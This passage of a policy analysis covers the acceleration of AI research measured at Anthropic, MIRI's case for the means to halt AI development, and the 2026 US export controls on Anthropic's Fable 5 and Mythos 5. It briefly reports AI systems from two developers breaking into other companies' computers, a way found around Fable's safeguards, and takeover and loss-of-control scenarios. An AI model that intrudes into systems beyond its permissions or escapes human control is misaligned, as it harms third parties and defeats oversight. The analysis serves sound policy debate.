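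Anyone who waits for clear evidence may find that the evidence becomes less clear as models become more capable. Wasil and colleagues warned in 2024 that scientists might not agree about a threat until an emergency was dangerously close.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence of how much faster AI development has become. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

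The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could list what was missing, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A government with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have to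 worry about that.

An official who followed only public models could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, explains that those models could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report.

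In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She took no part in the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If better methods used to supply half to two-thirds of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

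Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

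If better models keep speeding up research, progress could compound, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But discoveries get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is stronger, partly because the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI, unless people deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, whom the American testing office had hired to lead its safety work, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers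 to pause. If Christiano is right, it may be too late for a government to start from nothing.

### The case for slower change

METR's results are also consistent with a much smaller acceleration. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be too low. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

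Even if AI caused all of the 1.4-times acceleration, Cotra's method implies that researchers get only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much work done. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have argued that a better score on well-specified tasks may not mean equal progress on messier work.

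The difference matters for p. Suppose a government needs 12 months to set up a testing office and would have had 18 months' warning of a dangerous model at the old pace. At 1.4 times that pace, it would have about 13 months, so it could wait for the warning and still have the office ready just in time. At twice the old pace, it would have nine months, and waiting would be a mistake. METR's evidence is compatible with both rates.

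This uncertainty favours preparing, because preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. Early preparation wastes some money and creates some risk of misuse, but a government that waits too long may face an emergency without anyone who understands it. This argument holds only for preparations that cost little and carry little risk of misuse, so it doesn't justify the most expensive or intrusive ones.

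### Options that information cannot preserve

A government could have excellent information and still be unable to stop a dangerous development. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could well cause human extinction.

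Under Barnett's system, countries would move AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training runs above a certain size, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and check that other countries did the same. He concentrates on training because it is easier to control than running the finished model. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone can then run it on a few.

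Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a system harder or impossible. He considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible:

- continued progress in algorithms
- new kinds of AI that need much less computing power to train, or that become more capable by running for longer
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
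- the release of a model that can operate without human help.

Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because other governments couldn't be sure that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a cheap portable drive.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A good consumer graphics card might do 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today, and memory isn't a problem, that card could train an equally good model in a year once methods had improved about 30,000-fold. That improvement would take roughly nine years at the slow rate and two and a half at the fast one. Long before then, anyone trying to stop dangerous training would have to monitor a huge number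 of small computers.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are, and a government may recognise one only after passing it. He would have them require companies to report incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' abilities, which fits easily with Winter and Bullock's plan. But he also wants governments to require chips that work only if they report their location, discourage direct sales to small buyers, and use export controls to keep chip production concentrated. Some of these rules would limit what people can buy.

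None of these measures would do much about algorithms, which keep improving every month. Barnett says this progress is almost impossible to reverse. Chip tracking might give governments more time, and reporting might reveal a dangerous model before its release. But if better algorithms will close the window, only restrictions on research would keep it open, and Barnett would not introduce those until governments decide to restrain AI.

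### MIRI's four scenarios

In a research agenda published a year earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and his colleague Aaron Scher explained why they want this option. The agenda compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
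| US National Project: Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies lead, with limited government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries deter one another from going too far | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They called Light-Touch "extremely unsafe". Under Light-Touch, the government might require companies to protect their models from theft and might see more of what the companies are doing, but it wouldn't run AI development. Winter and Bullock's plan would probably count as Light-Touch until an emergency.

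Barnett and Scher considered three ways a Light-Touch world might end well. One country could use advanced AI to gain control over everyone else's AI, defensive technology could keep up with new weapons, or countries could agree to monitor one another while continuing to develop AI. All three require developers to find a fairly easy way to make AI do what people intend, and Barnett and Scher doubt that one exists. They also doubt that defences can keep up, especially against biological weapons. They accept that Light-Touch would bring economic benefits quickly and would alarm China less than a national project.

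The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they depend heavily on the belief that people would lose control of superintelligent AI by default. Someone who doubts this could reasonably give Light-Touch a much better rating. The agenda makes a stronger case for the narrower claim that watching a danger develop doesn't help much if nobody can stop it.

### Replies to MIRI

Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger, since authoritarian countries would continue the research. Barnett agrees that one country can't reduce it alone, so he wants international checks. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can find a copied model or a secret research team, as Barnett partly concedes.

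Politics is another obstacle. Winter and Bullock say that a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, and that people who want one should still support better information and expertise in the meantime. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a testing office as too little, but it doesn't address the worry that governments will lose their chance to act while they are collecting reports.

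More seriously, a government that can locate every advanced chip, and stop it from working if it moves, has great power over anyone who depends on AI. So e in the decision rule could be much larger for Barnett's system than for a testing office. Misuse could also be hard to reverse, and Barnett and Scher give even their favoured scenario a medium risk of lasting bad government.

There also has to be a limit to the argument that governments must act early because they can't see where the point of no return is. Governments could have used the same reasoning to restrict AI in 2015. Assessing each measure separately is more useful. Locating the largest stocks of chips costs little and would help enforce existing export controls, even if nobody ever wants to halt AI. Chips that can be disabled remotely need a much stronger justification.

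Some preparations, such as granting emergency powers, can reasonably wait. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, so Congress can grant such powers quickly and gains little by granting them years early. But it can't produce experienced model testers that quickly. Laws written in a panic are often too broad, so officials could draft a narrow one now, specify which findings would justify it, and leave Congress to pass it only if testers made those findings.

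## How the United States moved from a hands-off policy to restricting models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two frontier AI models, and their developer took both offline worldwide. Less than a year earlier, the same administration had published a plan to remove regulations that hindered AI companies.

People who distrust government capacity could say they predicted this, since they believe a government that employs AI experts and reads companies' reports will eventually use both to control the companies. People who want government to prepare had predicted instead that an unprepared government would end up controlling AI anyway, and would do it clumsily.

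Winter and Bullock describe the first worry as the danger that regulators who are given new powers may imagine problems that call for them. They can't promise that this won't happen, but they point out that reporting duties, model tests, whistleblower protection and better hiring aren't "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". They also think that the more a government knows, the less heavy-handed it will have to be in an emergency.

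Both predictions were made before June. In May, David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly warned President Trump that a voluntary review of new models could become de facto licensing. A few days later, two law professors, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that if the White House had no orderly process when an AI threat arrived, it would improvise one under political pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

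### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the model's ability to find software flaws alarmed part of the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped lead the response.

On 5 May CAISI announced new agreements with developers that let officials test models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as part of a broader change of direction. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

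The White House meanwhile drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government a model up to 90 days before release. It invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, and Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

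A 90-day review would have been long relative to the pace of releases. Neil Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have had about six models to examine at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day review.

Trump's supporters were divided. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had urged him to make testing compulsory.

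### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The review period was now 30 days, and Sacks had dropped his opposition. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, IAPP reports.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give officials early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. The tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify.

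The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it odd that the Treasury would run it instead of CISA or NIST, and suspected that Bessent's influence was the reason.

The order's disclaimer of licensing is narrow. According to the text in the Federal Register, nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. A later section preserves every power that departments already have by law, so although the order created no licensing system, it left the Commerce Department free to restrict a model under some other law. That section also makes the order unenforceable in court, so a company that relied on the disclaimer couldn't sue over it.

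The order also doesn't explain what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the developer could apparently go ahead, but would know that the government might retaliate. J. Benton Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticizes the order more generally, arguing that it rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

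### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina who sees government testing as a way to compete with China, objected on 26 June. He supported the NSA's new role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

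Officials have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. They could still publish a short statement about how serious a weakness is and whether other models share it. Within days, the government and Anthropic were arguing about both questions.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. Fable is a restricted version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that it offered only to selected users. Another company, reportedly Amazon, then told the government it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says officials never explained why, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

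On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. Sacks, defending the government, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. LBC reports that the company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would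 "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right. CAISI had tested the models days earlier but could no longer publish its findings.

Lutnick's department decided without a formal review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House hearing in July that the department didn't need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked about a call from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler neither confirmed nor denied the call but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had evaluated the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which CAISI's findings had little influence. If both accounts are accurate, CAISI did the testing but other people drew the conclusions.

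### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology important to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, privately notifying it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

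Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but there was no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide restriction.

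The harder legal question is whether someone who queries a model has received an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Here, the technology would most naturally be the model's weights, which stay on the company's computers when a customer uses the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of software isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS didn't yet have that power.

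The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can often work out how a program was written from the version a computer runs, but giving a foreigner that version doesn't count as this kind of export. Distillation is also slow and indirect, so treating it more strictly than reverse engineering would be strange.

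Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This theory better explains what officials feared. But it would justify blocking dangerous answers, and would justify banning all access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Dean Ball expects courts to settle such disputes eventually, and thinks the First Amendment will matter most because people use language models to produce speech (quoted in Zvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

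### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic met officials from CAISI and the national cyber director's office on 15 June without reaching agreement. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick also said, without defining the term, that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

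The public lost access to Fable for 18 days, a shorter delay than many sceptics of regulation had feared. But a company that had already built Fable into its products had no warning, so it couldn't plan for the interruption as it could for a 30-day review.

For two weeks, the letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from using Mythos 5 without a licence. This kind of restriction can delay a developer more than a late public release does, because researchers who lose their best model may take longer to build the next one. The researchers who lost access may have included some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

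### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called the restriction short-term. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Nobody has published a legal order behind that request. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that didn't pause a release when officials asked.

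The framework Trump had ordered for voluntary AI safety tests was ready by the deadline at the start of August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House would discuss the framework with companies but wouldn't immediately explain how it would measure or report results. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

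Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text on 7 August and later sued for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October officials said they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and refused to release any. One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, which they withheld under exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged documents. The refusal came despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

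Companies that have seen the framework have an advantage over those that haven't. A new company can't prepare for a test without knowing what it measures. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted it to publish the text. The government could publish the procedure and still keep the test questions secret, much as a driving examiner explains what counts as a failure without revealing the route.

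As of early November the framework was still secret, so the public couldn't tell whether it required developers to temporarily withhold new models from Britain's testers, as the White House had asked them to do in September.

| Action | Legal basis | Who decided | Could a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | Trump, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify | Yes, on paper |
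| Halt to CAISI's reports | Apparently an internal instruction | Administration officials, not publicly named | It didn't apply to developers |
| Letter of 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Lutnick | No |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None made public | Officials asked and OpenAI agreed | Yes, at some risk |
| Framework of 31 July | The June order | Treasury, NSA and CISA, in consultation with others | Officially yes |

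### The agencies that have to do the work

CISA, which protects civilian government networks and helps hospitals and utilities defend theirs, entered this period much weaker. According to the Brennan Center, which is critical of the administration, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. It had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and the White House had proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA had avoided steep cuts but lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury knows how to protect banks, but the Brennan Center doubts that it can lead the government's whole response to AI.

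The June order directed the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, although it would have been easier to keep the ones who had left CISA.

BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The increase alone was about twelve times CAISI's budget. Most of it would presumably go towards policing exports of chips and other goods, but the administration was still asking for far more money to enforce export controls than to find out which models were dangerous.

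### Licensing without a law

Ball, who had helped write the administration's 2025 plan, became one of the sharpest critics of what followed. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, he said that the order had really created an involuntary licensing system. The main problem, he wrote, was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

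The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. Its main concern is favouritism. It gives the hypothetical example that the government, which can choose trusted partners in secret, could give the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election and leave out the Democrats. The center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

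Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published a similar analysis in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent support.

Kessler gave the critics some of their best evidence when he told the House hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, and that developers now understood it could use them on anyone who skipped the voluntary path. Developers will find it hard to see the path as optional when they hear this from the official in charge of export licences.

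The term "de facto licensing" therefore fairly describes June and early July, when the government forced one company to withdraw its models and cleared another's for release. It is harder to say whether the term still applies, because the framework is secret and no developer appears to have tested it by publicly refusing.

Supporters of light regulation had worried about this from the start. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the president for rejecting compulsory licensing but warned that a review based on classified tests could "grow teeth later" (International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)). He feared that future officials might use the review to influence what models say, and that only rich companies could cope with the delays. He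 compared the review to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s proposal for an encryption device that would have let the government unlock users' messages.

Stout also doubted that each new model adds enough danger to justify a separate review, because models seem to improve gradually at finding software flaws. Britain's tests of Mythos Preview only partly support him. On average, the model got only moderately further through a simulated attack than the next best model, which looks like steady progress. But it was also the first to take over the whole network, which would matter more to the victim of an attack.

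The R Street Institute objected to using export controls to restrict models, because officials enforce those controls by tracking physical goods through a few points where they can be stopped, and software has no such points. Anthropic's global shutdown supports this argument, since the company could obey a rule about foreigners only by cutting off Americans too.

In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht described the government's moves as "mad executive scrambles" rather than parts of a master plan. He wrote that officials often partly reverse these moves, but that the state still ends up with a little more control each time.

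### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The June letter may have had as much to do with Anthropic as with its models. During contract negotiations in February, the company had insisted that the Defense Department not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said only the Pentagon could set such rules. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which largely shut it out of defence work. Klare counts the dispute among the reasons for the administration's change of approach.

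On 6 June, six days before the export-control letter, Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It banned unlawful surveillance of Americans but let agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. A federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

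Some evidence suggests that the quarrel affected the June decision. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, and Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Allies of the administration denied any connection.

Spite can't explain everything, though, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract the day after the government punished Anthropic. Perhaps officials would have treated any developer cautiously that month but were gentler with a company they liked. They may also have approached OpenAI partly to avoid looking vindictive.

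### What June says about the two predictions

If the government had closed CAISI in 2025 and collected nothing from developers, Lutnick would still have had the 2018 export-control Act, and Amazon could still have phoned the White House. The power officials used did not depend on the government's capacity to gather information and build expertise, which sceptics distrust. To prevent the June letter by weakening the government, Congress would have had to limit the Act.

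The timing also fits poorly with the sceptics' theory that officials will gather knowledge first and use it for control later. In June, officials imposed controls before the new testing process existed. Kessler's warning then made it harder for companies to refuse the tests.

Sacks was still right that a voluntary review would turn into something close to licensing. It did so within weeks, though largely because of a letter he defended.

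Britain's institute is much larger than CAISI, yet Britain hasn't forced any developer to withdraw a frontier model. This proves little, because the institute has no power to restrict anyone and most of the leading developers are American. But it shows that a government can build considerable expertise for three years without using it to force a model's withdrawal.

The prediction that government control would be clumsy was more accurate. Officials who feared Chinese and Russian spies restricted access for all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers. They acted without a formal review by other agencies, published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, and reversed the decision in under three weeks.

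Ignorance was only part of the problem. CAISI had competent testers who had examined the models, and better-informed officials might still have dismissed their findings. The government also lacked an agreed procedure for judging how dangerous a weakness is, with rules on who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. Signing the order on 21 May wouldn't have produced one in time. If the draft gave agencies the same 60 days, the framework would have been due on 20 July, more than a month after the letter.

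The episode also exposes a weakness in Winter and Bullock's reply, which relies on Congress and the White House to restrain overeager regulators. In June, the pressure came from political appointees and people around the president, and Congress did little beyond asking questions afterwards. More experts in the agencies would have helped only if the president's staff had wanted to hear from them.

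I think the events favor the critics of a hands-off policy over its defenders, but only moderately, because this was one episode under an unusually personal style of government, and the bad feeling between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have made it worse. The episode more firmly supports Winter and Bullock's assumption that governments will eventually want some control over very capable AI. An unnamed source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation", yet his administration restricted a model about two months after Mythos appeared.

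### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace this arrangement with a law. Transformer compared them early that month and reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
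|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties without their developers intending it, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

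Schiff's bill would openly create a licensing system. If it had been law in June, Anthropic and the government would have had their dispute before Fable's launch, when no customers depended on the model yet. But every advanced model would need permission, including the many that raise no concerns. Trahan's bill would interfere less with ordinary releases, but without binding standards, developers might again struggle to predict what would lead the regulator to block a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators already working inside Anthropic might have assessed the weakness in Fable's safeguards within hours, without relying on a tip from another company.

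Winter and Bullock would build the expertise first, but all three proposals would create the testers and the power to block models together. Sceptics who fear that expertise leads to control would therefore find both in the same bill. The proposals would also put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. A new regulator wouldn't by itself stop a commerce secretary from sending another letter under the 2018 Act. To prevent that, Congress would also have to limit the older power, or at least subject its use on AI models to the same disclosure and appeals.

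Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028.
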